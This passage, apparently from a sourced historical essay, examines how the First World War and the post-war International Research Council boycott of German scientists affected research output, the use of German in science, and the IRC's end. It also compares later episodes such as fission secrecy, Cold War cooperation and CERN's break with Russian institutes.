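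Losing access to the very best work did the most harm. Among scientists who had relied equally on the enemy camp, the drop in papers published was about twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%, and more than four times as large as for those who had depended on the top 5%. Good but less exceptional work was presumably easier to replace with research from their own side.

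The economists also tried to measure breakthroughs. The Nobel archives record who was nominated but not always for which paper, so the economists used each nominee's most-cited paper from before his last nomination. For the American physicist Arthur Compton, this was his 1923 article on how X-rays scatter. Before the war, a scientist in a field that relied on foreign frontier research had about one chance in a thousand of publishing such a paper in any given year. For a field like American biochemistry, the estimated chance fell by about the same amount, to roughly zero. This estimate is very imprecise, because the sample included only 234 nominees and a few papers could change the result considerably.

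Scientists in these fields also introduced fewer new words in their titles. The economists used new words as a sign of new concepts, since "isotope", "hormone" and "superconductor" all entered science in these years. Later patents also contained fewer of the new words. A few words have a large effect on this count. "Magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens, appeared more than 9,000 times in patents, while "electroencephalogram" appeared seven times. The economists therefore capped the highest values, and they still found a decline.

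Scientists who had published more than their field's average before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as those who had published less, partly because they had been producing more. The less productive scientists lost a larger share of their pre-war output. For science as a whole, the absolute loss probably matters more, because the most productive scientists wrote most of the papers.

### Could the war itself explain the loss?

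Professors might have published less because they had died, were building weapons or were worried about their sons. Iaria and colleagues collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that the scientists in their sample, including those who had relied on foreign research, did not die at an unusual rate during the war. But the sample contains only people with university posts by 1914, and the war mostly killed younger men, so the figures leave out whatever science lost when researchers died before getting a post.

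Weapons research does not seem to explain the decline either, since the estimate was almost the same without chemists. The estimate also held when the economists compared only scientists in the same field, camp and year, such as biologists in Britain and the United States, and when they allowed for fighting on a country's territory and its number of deaths. The decline remained when they counted only journals from a scientist's own camp, so it does not seem to be due only to enemy journals no longer accepting papers.

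American scientists provide a useful check because the war wasn't fought on their soil. Their output had been rising until 1914 in the fields that relied most on research from countries that later became enemies. It then dropped sharply and did not recover until 1930. With only 11 fields to compare, the break in the trend falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The comparison with friendly countries is less convincing. If lost contact with the enemy caused the decline, scientists who had relied on research from friendly countries should have suffered much less. The estimates suggest that they lost about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research, and this smaller loss could be due to chance. But in the main test the difference between the two losses could also be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about 14% of the time even if both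 groups had lost equally. The difference is clear in some stricter versions of the test. Enemy research probably mattered more, but part of the damage may have come from the difficulty of working across any border in wartime.

### How much did the boycott add?

The estimates for papers, breakthroughs and patents treat everything after 1914 as one period, so they cannot show how much of the loss the boycott caused. Yearly publication figures fell soon after the war began, years before the boycott, and still showed no recovery in 1930, four years after the boycott ended. The sample also contains no scientists who started their careers after 1914, so it cannot show whether younger scientists made up the loss.

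Citations are easier to divide by period, and Iaria and colleagues did this for the gap between home and enemy citations. Iaria and Waldinger instead measured what they call a citation penalty, which is how much less likely a paper was to cite a given recent paper from the enemy camp than one from its own. They also separated the Central Powers' papers from the Allies'. The table compares each period with the years before the war.

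| Period | Widening of the gap (2018) | Rise in Central papers' penalty against Allied work (2015) | Rise in Allied papers' penalty against Central work (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 22 points | Not significant | 30% |
| Early boycott, 1919–1921 | 25 points for the whole boycott | 141% | 78% |
| Late boycott, 1922–1925 | 25 points for the whole boycott | 47% | 50% |
| After the boycott | 19 points | Back to pre-war level | Back to pre-war level |

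On the 2015 measure, the first years of peace were worse than the war, especially for German and Austrian scientists. That fits a strict boycott that weakened over time. However, both measures count only references to the previous five years of research, which for a 1919 paper means work from 1915 onwards. Some of the low citation counts in 1919 and 1920 must therefore be due to journals that had not arrived during the war. The German currency was also losing value in these years, which made foreign journals very expensive for German libraries.

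The two versions disagree on other points. In 2015 the economists found that citations returned to normal after 1926, and that scientists in neutral countries had cited both camps less during the war and the boycott. In 2018 they found only a partial recovery after 1926 and no decline in citations by neutral scientists. The later study is larger and peer-reviewed, so its results deserve more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on any exact figure for the boycott years.

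Iaria and Waldinger found that German and Austrian research from the war and boycott years had reached Allied scientists by the early 1930s at the latest. But when the data ended in 1932, scientists in the Central Powers were still citing Allied papers published from 1919 to 1921 unusually little, so some of that work may never have reached them.

Iaria and Waldinger's last piece of evidence is that few Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work during the First World War, and the numbers stayed low for another three or four years. They recovered sooner after the Second World War, even though it was far more destructive. Iaria and Waldinger rightly present this only as suggestive, since the two post-war periods differed in many other ways, including government spending on science.

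The boycott most likely prolonged a loss that began with the war. In the early 1920s, German journals still arrived late, though French ones no longer did, and most congresses were closed to Germans. Nobody has shown how many papers or discoveries the IRC's rules themselves prevented.

### Quantum mechanics during the boycott

The development of quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and their parts behave, is the strongest evidence against any claim that the boycott crippled science. Heisenberg worked out the first version in Göttingen in 1925, while the IRC's rules still barred Germans. Schrödinger, an Austrian working in neutral Zürich, produced a second version the next year. Much of the rest came from Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. German scientists also won 16 Nobel Prizes between 1918 and 1932, compared with 15 between 1901 and 1915, although several of the later prizes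 rewarded pre-war work.

These successes are less of a problem for Iaria and colleagues' study than they might seem, because it predicts that scientists suffer most when the best research is abroad. German theoretical physicists already had much of it at home, so they had far less to lose than Italian physicists. One version of the calculation also adjusts separately for each field in each camp in each year, so an exceptional run by German and Austrian physicists can't hide a loss elsewhere.

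The physicists were not isolated either. In 1922 Bohr lectured at Göttingen on his latest ideas about the structure of the atom, in a series sometimes called the "Bohr Festival". Heisenberg, James Franck, Max Born and Wolfgang Pauli were in the audience, and Heisenberg later held a joint appointment at Göttingen and Copenhagen. Bohr thought contact with leading scientists abroad was even more important for someone from a small country. Ideas also reached the Allied countries without help from any union. In the summer of 1925 Heisenberg sent the proofs of his first paper on quantum mechanics to a colleague in Cambridge, who passed them to Paul Dirac. Within months Dirac had developed his own version of the theory.

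Quantum mechanics is therefore poor evidence that cutting scientists off does no harm. It is better evidence that the exclusion failed at one of its purposes, which was to end German leadership in science. Citations also fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among those of the Central Powers. The Allies probably did considerable damage to their own research by cutting contact with the strongest scientific country in Europe.

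### The decline of German

Before the war, scientists published roughly a third of their work in German, a third in French and a third in English, with large differences between fields. Michael Gordin, a historian of science, gives this estimate in The World's *How did English become the language of science?* (2014) and calls the war "the first major shock" to the system. German was especially strong in chemistry, where German publications supplied 45% of the articles covered by *Chemical Abstracts*, an American index, in 1909.

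The founders of the IRC made French and English the only official languages of the new bodies. *Languages and Politics of International Scientific Communication in Central Eastern Europe* (Reinbothe, 2010) describes how this changed habits in Poland and Czechoslovakia, where German had been widespread as a language of science. The Polish astronomer Tadeusz Banachiewicz, who had belonged to an international society that worked in German before the war, now preferred to speak French. At a 1924 anthropology congress in Prague, the organisers banned German. Germany's ambassador reported that the Czechs had asked for the ban and that it forced many members to speak French although they knew German much better. He was not a neutral witness, but the proceedings show that everyone spoke French except three Czechoslovak speakers, who used English, and an Argentine, who used Spanish.

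French gained more than any other language in Prague, but it later declined as well. The boycott can help explain why scientists used less German, but not why they eventually settled on English.

*The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013) attributes an "enduring decline" of German to the boycott, but also mentions two other causes. Some German scientists and institutions staged a counter-boycott, which delayed their return to international bodies where they could have pressed for the use of German. After 1945, American scientists promoted English through their language and publication policies. Many American states restricted the teaching of German during the First World War, which may also have contributed to the decline.

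The Nazi government did further damage. In 1933 it dismissed a fifth of Germany's physics faculty and an eighth of its biology professors, according to Popular Science's *FYI*, mainly because they were Jews or socialists. Many went to Britain or the United States and began publishing in English. Even then, the shift to English was slow. During the 1950s and 1960s scientists published most of their work in English or Russian, and Gordin places the decisive turn to English in the 1970s.

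The boycott probably reduced the use of German most at congresses and in official bodies, where the organisers could choose the language. They had much less control over what scientists read. In 1930, four years after the IRC lifted its ban, the German scientific publisher Springer still earned about 60% of its turnover from exports.

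## Why did the boycott end in 1926, and why did Germany still stay out?

By July 1925 most of the votes cast in the International Research Council (IRC) favoured ending the ban on the Central Powers, but the council's rules kept the ban in place for another year. The members repealed it in June 1926, after France and Germany had begun to settle their differences by treaty. The German academies then turned down the invitation to join, although their government wanted them to accept.

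### The first protests

Neutral countries first tried to change the rule in July 1922, at the second assembly of the International Research Council (IRC). The Allied majority decided it was not advisable to amend the statutes. The assembly also made IRC membership a condition for joining any union. It invited Egypt, Peru and Morocco to join the IRC, according to the notes that the IRC printed with its statutes. Morocco was a French protectorate, so France could probably count on its vote.

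MacLeod finds that the Swedish academy did most to bring the Germans back, with some help from the Dutch. The academy had to contend with reports like those Hale passed on to Schuster in 1921, which came from American colleagues who had visited Germany. They said that the people around the academies were extremely reactionary, felt no remorse about the war and were eager for the old empire to return. Hale had these impressions second-hand, but he thought the question of Germany was the main difficulty facing the new organisation.

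Some Allied scientists soon agreed with the neutrals that the ban should end. *Ex-Enemy Scientists* (1922), a short cable in the New Zealand Times, reports that the Australian National Research Council, meeting in Sydney in August 1922, unanimously supported ending it and resolved to take the matter up with London. Australia had fought Germany from the first weeks of the war, so neutral sympathies can't explain its protest. By 1923 the chemist William Albert Noyes, a powerful figure in the American Chemical Society, also wanted German chemists admitted, and Fox writes that many Americans agreed with him.

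Gösta Mittag-Leffler tried to ease tensions through *Acta Mathematica*, the journal he had founded in 1882 and edited from neutral Sweden, by asking leading mathematicians in France, Germany and other countries to write for it. In March 1922 he made a bolder request, asking Edmund Landau in Göttingen to write, preferably in English, about the life's work of the French mathematician Camille Jordan, who had died that January. He told Landau that the article would help both Germany and the revival of international science.

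Landau refused, in a letter that Siegmund-Schultze has published. His first reasons were professional. He had never read Jordan's main book, and Jordan had not sent him a single paper in return for the hundreds Landau had posted to him since 1899. His other reasons were political. Throughout the war Landau had kept sending his books and papers to his French correspondents, and only one, a priest who taught mathematics in Paris, had thanked him. Landau stopped sending them at about the time the Allies founded the IRC and held their congress in Strasbourg, with the aged Jordan as honorary president. He wrote that Germans had already restored relations with the leading scholars of England, America, Italy and Poland, and that it was not for them to make the first move towards France.

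He also regretted that two Scandinavian friends had gone to Strasbourg. Mittag-Leffler defended one of them, the Dane Niels Erik Nørlund, saying he had gone to get the meeting called a congress "de mathématiciens" (of mathematicians) instead of "des mathématiciens" (of *the* mathematicians), since so many mathematicians were missing. The congress agreed, but Picard later used the old name.

### An open congress in Edinburgh

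Physiologists did not have to follow the IRC's rule. They had held regular congresses since 1889 but had no union of their own until 1953, so each host could decide whom to invite. In 1920 the hosts in Paris excluded physiologists from the defeated countries. The next congress, in Edinburgh in 1923, was open to everyone. Cervero's *Science and politics* describes the Edinburgh congress using papers he found in the university's physiology library.

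The organiser, Edward Sharpey-Schafer, had lost both his sons in the war, but he opposed any ban based on nationality and invited physiologists from everywhere. French and Belgian colleagues threatened to stay away if Germans came. In January 1923 the American Physiological Society wrote to support him, saying that "science knows no creed". A women's hostel offering rooms to delegates promised to try to "divide the Germans from the French".

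Some of the French and Belgians did stay away, but more than 400 physiologists attended. They heard John Macleod of Toronto lecture on insulin, a few months before he shared a Nobel Prize for its discovery. Sharpey-Schafer had shown that an open congress could succeed even without some of the French. His losses also made him unusually well placed to try it, because few people could accuse him of taking the war lightly.

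### From New York to Toronto

The mathematicians did have a union, so they could not open their congress in the same way. At Strasbourg in 1920, two American delegates offered on the spot to host the 1924 congress in New York. When they got home, it became clear that most American mathematicians and politicians would not support a congress that excluded the Central Powers. By 1922 a group of Canadians led by John C. Fields, after whom the Fields Medal is named, had offered Toronto instead.

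The Canadians did hold the congress in Toronto, still without the Central Powers. G. H. Hardy, who had said in 1921 that he would never attend such a meeting, kept his word. Oswald Veblen, one of the leading American mathematicians, also refused to go. Edwin Bidwell Wilson, who attended, told Fields afterwards that every mathematician at Harvard had stayed away. Fields replied that George Birkhoff, the best known of them, had been on a lecture tour in California.

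The mathematicians who went to Toronto did not like the ban either. Representatives of the American Mathematical Society proposed a resolution to lift it, which the congress passed. Almost immediately, a plan to hold the 1928 congress in Belgium fell through, and Italy offered to host it.

In December 1924 Wilson described the quarrel in a letter to Picard. He began by saying that he did not like the Germans and never had. But he explained that before the war Germany had almost always sent the largest delegation apart from the host country's, so for Americans with German friends or training, a congress without Germans was not international at all. He divided American mathematicians into three groups:

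- A very small minority, including himself, would rather meet the French if they had to choose.
- A much larger minority would rather meet the Germans.
- The majority would be satisfied only if they could meet both.

Wilson had attended an informal discussion in Toronto among a dozen leading American mathematicians. Only Virgil Snyder said he did not care whether the French stayed away so long as the Germans could come. The others who spoke only wanted to be free to talk to both the French and the Germans, and were not asking the two to make friends with each other.

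He expected real friendliness between French and German scientists to take perhaps 30 to 50 years. Sixty years after the American Civil War, he pointed out, the North and South still voted along the old lines. He thought organising scientists by nation would slow this further by strengthening their sense of being on opposing sides, so each scientist should come to a congress as an individual. He predicted that subjects without a union under the IRC, such as physics, would have truly international congresses sooner than mathematics.

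Wilson was wrong that physics had no union, but he was right in practice because its members had left the union dormant. German physicists returned to the Solvay Conference in 1927, a year before German mathematicians returned to their congress. The physiologists' congress in Edinburgh also fits his argument, but the earlier one in Paris does not, because the French physiologists excluded Germans without any union telling them to. The lack of a central body let willing hosts invite Germans but did not prevent others from excluding them.

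### One vote short

The resolution in Toronto could not change the rule, because the mathematicians' union had to follow the IRC's statutes. The IRC's third assembly opened in Brussels on 7 July 1925. Australia, Sweden and Switzerland had each proposed ending the ban, and Denmark and the Netherlands had done so together. The Dutch and Swedish proposals won a majority of the votes but fell short of the two-thirds of all member countries' votes that an amendment needed.

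Picard calculated that this meant 53 votes, which implies a total of 79. Only 17 of the 31 member countries had sent delegates, with 52 votes between them. Even if every delegate had voted to admit Germany, the proposal would have fallen one vote short. Siegmund-Schultze writes that the assembly upheld the exclusion by a narrow margin, but that margin depended on the absent countries. One of them, Australia, had itself proposed a change. Absent countries could vote by post, but Australia's votes were evidently not counted among those available.

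France and Belgium proposed instead that membership of the League of Nations should make a country eligible for election to the IRC. The victors had founded the League after the war to keep the peace. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria already belonged to it, but Germany did not. The plan could therefore have admitted most of the Central Powers while keeping out the one that mattered most to science. The assembly did not adopt it either, but it showed that even the strictest members no longer defended excluding all the defeated countries.

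The assembly then unanimously re-elected Picard as president. Hendrik Lorentz proposed him, even though Lorentz had worked since the first months of the war to keep German and Allied physicists in touch. Those who wanted the Germans back were probably reluctant to drive out the French, and Wilson had found the same reluctance in Toronto. The physicists' union, which met in Brussels at the same time, unanimously called for full international membership as soon as possible.

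### Why the ban ended in June 1926

Three months later, at Locarno in Switzerland, Germany accepted its new borders with France and Belgium. The agreements were to take effect once Germany had joined the League. With tensions eased, the IRC held an extraordinary assembly in Brussels on 29 June 1926. Rutherford, representing Britain, proposed admitting Germany, although he had lost Moseley, his most gifted student, in the war. MacLeod reports that Norway, the United States, Japan and Italy supported the motion and only France, Belgium and Czechoslovakia opposed it. At the last moment these three withdrew their objections so that the vote could be unanimous.

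The assembly invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join, but not Turkey, the successor of the Ottoman Empire. Picard took the invitations badly. In a letter to the American Vernon Kellogg, who had replaced Hale on the executive in 1925, he called the future of Europe and the world uniquely worrying and wondered whether a form of civilisation was ending.

Historians differ on how much scientists and diplomats each did to end the boycott. Fox concludes that Locarno and the opening of the League left the IRC no choice but to review its statutes. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language after World War I* also links the end of the ban to Germany's entry into the League. But Germany did not join until September, ten weeks after the IRC voted, so the scientists were acting on the expectation that it would. Schroeder-Gudehus gives most of the credit to the neutral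 academies and says the pressure of European reconciliation completed their work.

The scientists' campaign had already won a majority in Brussels before the diplomats met at Locarno. In 1925 the ban survived more because of absent members than because of its supporters. By 1926 the remaining opponents were too weak to block a change if the other members voted. The IRC allotted votes by population, and the opponents needed 27 to stop an amendment. France had five, Czechoslovakia three and Belgium at least two.

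But a change required a two-thirds majority, not a simple one. France had allies in eastern Europe, such as Poland, that might not have voted against it while France and Germany were still enemies. Locarno made it easier for them to support a change. It also allowed the French scientists to give way when their own government did, which must have been less humiliating for Picard than losing a vote.

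The threat of neutral withdrawal is harder to judge. In September 1925 Niels and Harald Bohr told Augustus Trowbridge of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity that funded research in Europe, that the Scandinavian countries would most likely leave the IRC if the boycott continued. Trowbridge was surprised at how heated they were. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had only about four votes between them, but if they had left and taken the Dutch and Swiss with them, the IRC would again have looked like a club of wartime allies. But the Bohrs were speaking privately and could not commit the Scandinavian academies.

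Diplomacy alone was probably not enough to end the boycott. Locarno reconciled the French and German governments, yet the German academies still refused to join. Academies could evidently ignore a reconciliation their members did not share, so the IRC was able to change its rules in 1926 because most of its members already wanted to. Even without Locarno, the scientists would probably have changed the rules within a few years by collecting postal votes from the countries that had missed the assembly. But in that case the French and Belgians might well have left the IRC.

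### Why the German academies refused

Joining the League was a declared aim of German foreign policy. The government also wanted leading scholars to join the IRC but failed to persuade them. The Berlin academy was hostile to the idea, and both Planck and Haber opposed it.

MacLeod mentions two practical difficulties, but neither explains much about why Germany stayed out. The first is that the inflation of 1922 and 1923 had left German science without money for international projects. However, the currency had been stable for more than two years by the time the invitation came, and German scientists regularly travelled to congresses in the later 1920s. The second is that no single academy could represent the whole country, but the IRC's statutes also let a country join through a research council or its government.

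Politics explains the refusal better. Schroeder-Gudehus, whom MacLeod follows here, attributes it to a nationalist and anti-democratic group within German science. Its members opposed the Weimar Republic, the democracy that had replaced the empire, so a request from the republic's government was unlikely to persuade them. But Planck fits this description poorly. In 1915 he had persuaded the Berlin academy not to retaliate against its French members, and he had later qualified the manifesto in public. If he also opposed joining, resentment of the IRC must have extended well beyond the nationalists.

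Many German scientists had been conducting a counter-boycott for years. They argued that the exclusion was unjust, and that it was bound to fail because the rest of the world could not do without German science. The 1926 invitation seemed to prove them right, so they had little reason to be grateful for it. Picard was also still president of the organisation. In July 1917 he had told Hale that Germans used science as a means of domination and that the Allies would shut the doors firmly against them. A German academy that joined in 1926 would have joined on terms it had not helped to write.

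The historian Paul Forman, who compared international science to the Olympic Games, argued in a 1973 article that physicists in the Weimar Republic went on using the language of scientific internationalism, but used it to serve Germany. As in the Olympics, national greatness in science depended on recognition abroad, and Germany needed that recognition more after losing the war. On this view, Germans could condemn the IRC for betraying the international spirit of science and refuse to join it, both for the sake of Germany's prestige.

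A 1922 letter by Landau, a mathematician and no extremist, is a mild example of this way of talking. He hoped the French would regain contact with "the international scientific world", as if France had been shut out. He also said that his dignity had forced him to stop sending his papers to Paris. But he had sent his work to France for years without reply, and he wrote warmly of Hardy and other foreign friends. Forman's account better explains why German institutions stayed out than why individual Germans kept up their friendships abroad.

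The refusal hurt individual German scientists less than it might have, because they could now attend congresses and win foreign recognition in person even though their academies kept Germany out of the IRC. But Germany gave up a say in the decisions of the IRC, whose official languages remained French and English.

### Bologna and Liège

The first postwar congress of mathematicians open to every nationality met in Bologna in September 1928. Its main organiser, Salvatore Pincherle, was also president of the mathematicians' union and went out of his way to make everyone welcome. German mathematicians nevertheless quarrelled over whether to go.

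Ludwig Bieberbach and Erhard Schmidt, both professors in Berlin, refused to attend the congress. One of their complaints was about an excursion to Riva del Garda, a lakeside town that had belonged to Austria until Italy took it after the war. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who disliked French nationalism, was also reluctant to make peace. Siegmund-Schultze points out the paradox that these men boycotted a congress that was open to them because they hated the boycott. He thinks they reacted as people who had been insulted, and that their attitude helped keep the boycott alive.

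David Hilbert, whom the union's rules had kept out of its earlier congresses, led the Germans who went to Bologna. The congress gave them a standing ovation. Germany still did not belong to the union, but the organisers had stopped treating membership as a condition for taking part.

The chemists went further. German chemists took a growing part in their union while Ernst Cohen was its president, from 1925 to 1928. In September 1930 a large German delegation came to the union's assembly in Liège, the first Belgian city the German army had attacked in 1914. It too received a standing ovation. The assembly then elected Haber vice-president for four years, and members expected that he would probably become president, but he died in 1934.

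In 1919 supporters of the exclusion had cited poison gas as one reason for it. Eleven years later, in the country where Haber had directed the first gas attack, chemists elected him to one of the highest offices in their union. They evidently no longer thought that the use of gas disqualified a man from international work, though this did not mean they had forgiven it, and many of them had worked on gas themselves. Haber had opposed joining the IRC only four years earlier, so his election also shows how much the unions could now do without the academies.

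### The end of the International Research Council

The IRC had lost most of its authority by then, because scientists increasingly ignored its rules on membership. Its statutes were due to run out at the end of 1931. Its members began replacing it in July 1930, and a year later it became the International Council of Scientific Unions. Fox calls this far more than a change of administration. The new council was a federation of unions that ran their own affairs, whereas the IRC had been a central body that set up unions and told them whom to admit.

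The unions also had to change their rules. The astronomers' union had been founded under an agreement that was due to expire on 31 December 1931, so its members met in London that September and approved new statutes, as the *Report of the Executive Committee, 1932* (1932) records. The mathematicians' union, which had never done much, stopped functioning at about this time, but mathematicians continued to hold their congresses without it.

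The new council invited Germany to join. This time the Berlin academy was apparently willing to act as the German member, but the association of German academies refused again. Schroeder-Gudehus blames the failure to restore normal relations on members of the Allied and German academies who would not reconcile. Less bitter scientists on both sides increasingly ignored them and worked together where it made sense. They could also turn to bodies outside the IRC, such as the Rockefeller Foundation and the League's Institute of Intellectual Cooperation, which opened in Paris in the mid-1920s.

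Germany joined the International Council of Scientific Unions only after the Second World War. It joined the physicists' union in 1954, about thirty years after the physicists had first agreed to limit their union's activity until the Germans could join.

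## Did international science break down in the same way in later wars?

None of the Second World War, the Cold War or Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced another International Research Council. Scientists lost contact with colleagues on the other side in all three, but for different reasons. In 1940 physicists stopped publishing results on nuclear fission. During the Cold War governments controlled who could travel, while the international scientific unions tried to keep both sides as members. The war in Ukraine most resembles the First World War, because European laboratories and academies have cut off Russian institutions since 2022.

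### The fission secret

In December 1938 Otto Hahn, who had once served with Haber's gas troops, and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

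Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, follows Szilard's campaign through letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy and led the nuclear work at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" In mid-March 1939 the Columbia group found that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction just possible. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia that week. Fermi still believed that scientists had a moral duty to publish, but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back.

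Under Szilard and his friends' plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret.

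Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but the team also had practical reasons. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the team might lose the money to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies to leak to Germany, and a mistaken press release had persuaded them that Americans had already published the main result. The team's estimate, between three and four neutrons per split, appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

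Secrecy succeeded a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard this time, and the figure stayed secret. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, though even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

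In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with weapons, published the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The government had left scientists to control publication themselves, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

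In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The academies of 1914 were trying to punish colleagues, whereas these physicists were trying to keep a result from a government. Several of them came from Germany's allies or from countries it had occupied. Their pact to withhold publication failed in 1939 because one laboratory refused to join, but it worked in 1940 because France was collapsing and a committee with some standing made the request.

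### German scientists after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies saw German science as both a threat and something they could use. Britain held ten German scientists, including Hahn and Heisenberg, in a country house for six months and secretly recorded their conversations. The United States recruited German rocket engineers. In 1946 the occupying powers banned research with military uses, including applied nuclear physics.

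German scientists were back in some international bodies by the early 1950s. In 1953 West Germany signed the convention that created CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, together with France, Belgium and Britain. West Germany joined the international physics union the next year.

That is no faster than after the First World War, when the invitation came less than eight years after the armistice. But this delay had another cause, since West Germany did not exist until 1949. This time the Germans accepted. Western governments wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union, so its scientists had no reason to suspect that they were unwelcome. Germany's crimes were far worse than those of 1914, which suggests that the length of an exclusion depends less on guilt than on what the victors want after the war.

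### The Geophysical Year and Pugwash

The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), which had replaced the IRC, organised the International Geophysical Year from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, measured the Earth, its oceans and its upper atmosphere to a common timetable. They sent the results to shared data centres, including one in each of the two rival countries.

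An American satellite launched for the International Geophysical Year discovered the Van Allen radiation belts around the Earth. In 1959 the twelve countries that had worked in Antarctica during the Year signed a treaty reserving the continent for peaceful purposes. Scientists had shown that the United States and the Soviet Union could share Antarctica, though they did not negotiate the treaty themselves.

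Governments used the International Geophysical Year for political and military ends. An American policy paper of 1955 backed a scientific satellite partly because it would establish a right to fly over other countries, which the United States wanted for spy satellites. The Soviet Union won a propaganda victory with Sputnik. Secrecy also hindered the science. Australian scientists recorded signals from the second Sputnik, but the Soviets would not give them the code and the Australians would not hand over the recordings. Soviet physicists may have missed the radiation belts as a result. Mainland China withdrew because the organisers had admitted Taiwan.

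In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and the meetings became regular. Participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, three Americans and three Soviets proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the test ban treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

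In 1961 the staff of a United States Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as useful to Soviet propaganda. They had a point, because Soviet scientists could attend only with the state's permission. But for the same reason, Soviet leaders listened to the scientists who did attend. An independent dissident would have been a more honest partner, but much less useful without that influence.

### The rule against discrimination

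In 1919 a union had to exclude the Central Powers to belong to the IRC, but the IRC's successor, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), eventually made non-discrimination a condition of membership. The council was already urging non-discrimination in October 1958, according to a Science News headline, *ICSU Urges Non-Discrimination* (1958). A later assembly in Vienna promised to protect the right of members' representatives to take part "without any political discrimination", as Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP* reported. In 1974, after several countries had refused visas to scientists, the council recommended that unions obtain written assurances before arranging a meeting, according to ICSU's *Statutes of the International Council of Scientific Unions (Excerpts)*.

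The rule in its developed form, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *International Council for Science*, guarantees freedom of association, communication and movement in science without discrimination by citizenship, political stance, ethnic origin or several other factors. By 2011, accepting it was a basic condition of membership in the council, according to *Responsibilities of scientists underlined by scientific community* (2011).

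When two Israeli scholars lost their places on the boards of journals published in Britain, ICSU called this a flagrant breach of the rule. But it could not issue visas or give anyone their job back. The rule also had a gap that mattered later, because it protects scientists from discrimination over their citizenship but does not mention their employer.

### Russia since 2022

Russian academics divided publicly within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Leading scientists, including about 25 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, signed an open letter that put the blame "entirely with Russia" and demanded an immediate halt to the war, MyJoyOnline reported. The heads of most Russian universities signed a different letter. Plastun (2024) treats that letter as evidence that Russian scientific organisations support the war in *Science vs Propaganda*, a Ukrainian report that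 calls for stronger sanctions. In a passage Plastun quotes, the rectors called it especially important "to support our country, our army, which is defending our security", and to support the president.

The rectors who signed that letter pledged their institutions to the army, so it resembles the German university teachers' declaration of 16 October 1914 more than the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three. But rectors depend on the state for their posts, so their signatures are weak evidence of what professors thought. The dissenters also far outnumbered the four men who signed the "Manifesto to the Europeans".

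CERN's governing council froze new cooperation with Russia in March 2022. In December 2023 CERN (2023) announced that it would not renew its agreements with Belarus and Russia, which ran out in June and November 2024. All relations with institutions in the two countries would then cease. Two exceptions survived:

- Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. About 90 had moved to other laboratories for this purpose, CERN told AFP, in a report carried by The Moscow Times (2024).
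- CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation based in Dubna, near Moscow. The limits of March 2022 still apply to it, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) lists some of them: the two bodies cancelled joint conferences, and neither side's scientists may sit on the other's committees.

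Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, but several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). Just before CERN ended its collaboration with Russian institutes, fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them lived outside Geneva, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

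Critics at CERN and elsewhere point out that the laboratory did not end cooperation with Soviet scientists during the Cold War. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024) notes that this cooperation became formal in 1967. It survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the next year. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) finds one exclusion before Russia's, that of Serbia and Montenegro, which the United Nations Security Council had made mandatory. It adds that DESY, a German physics laboratory, went further than CERN by banning joint publications with Russian institutions. Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, argue that barring scientists from cooperation goes against the traditions of science.

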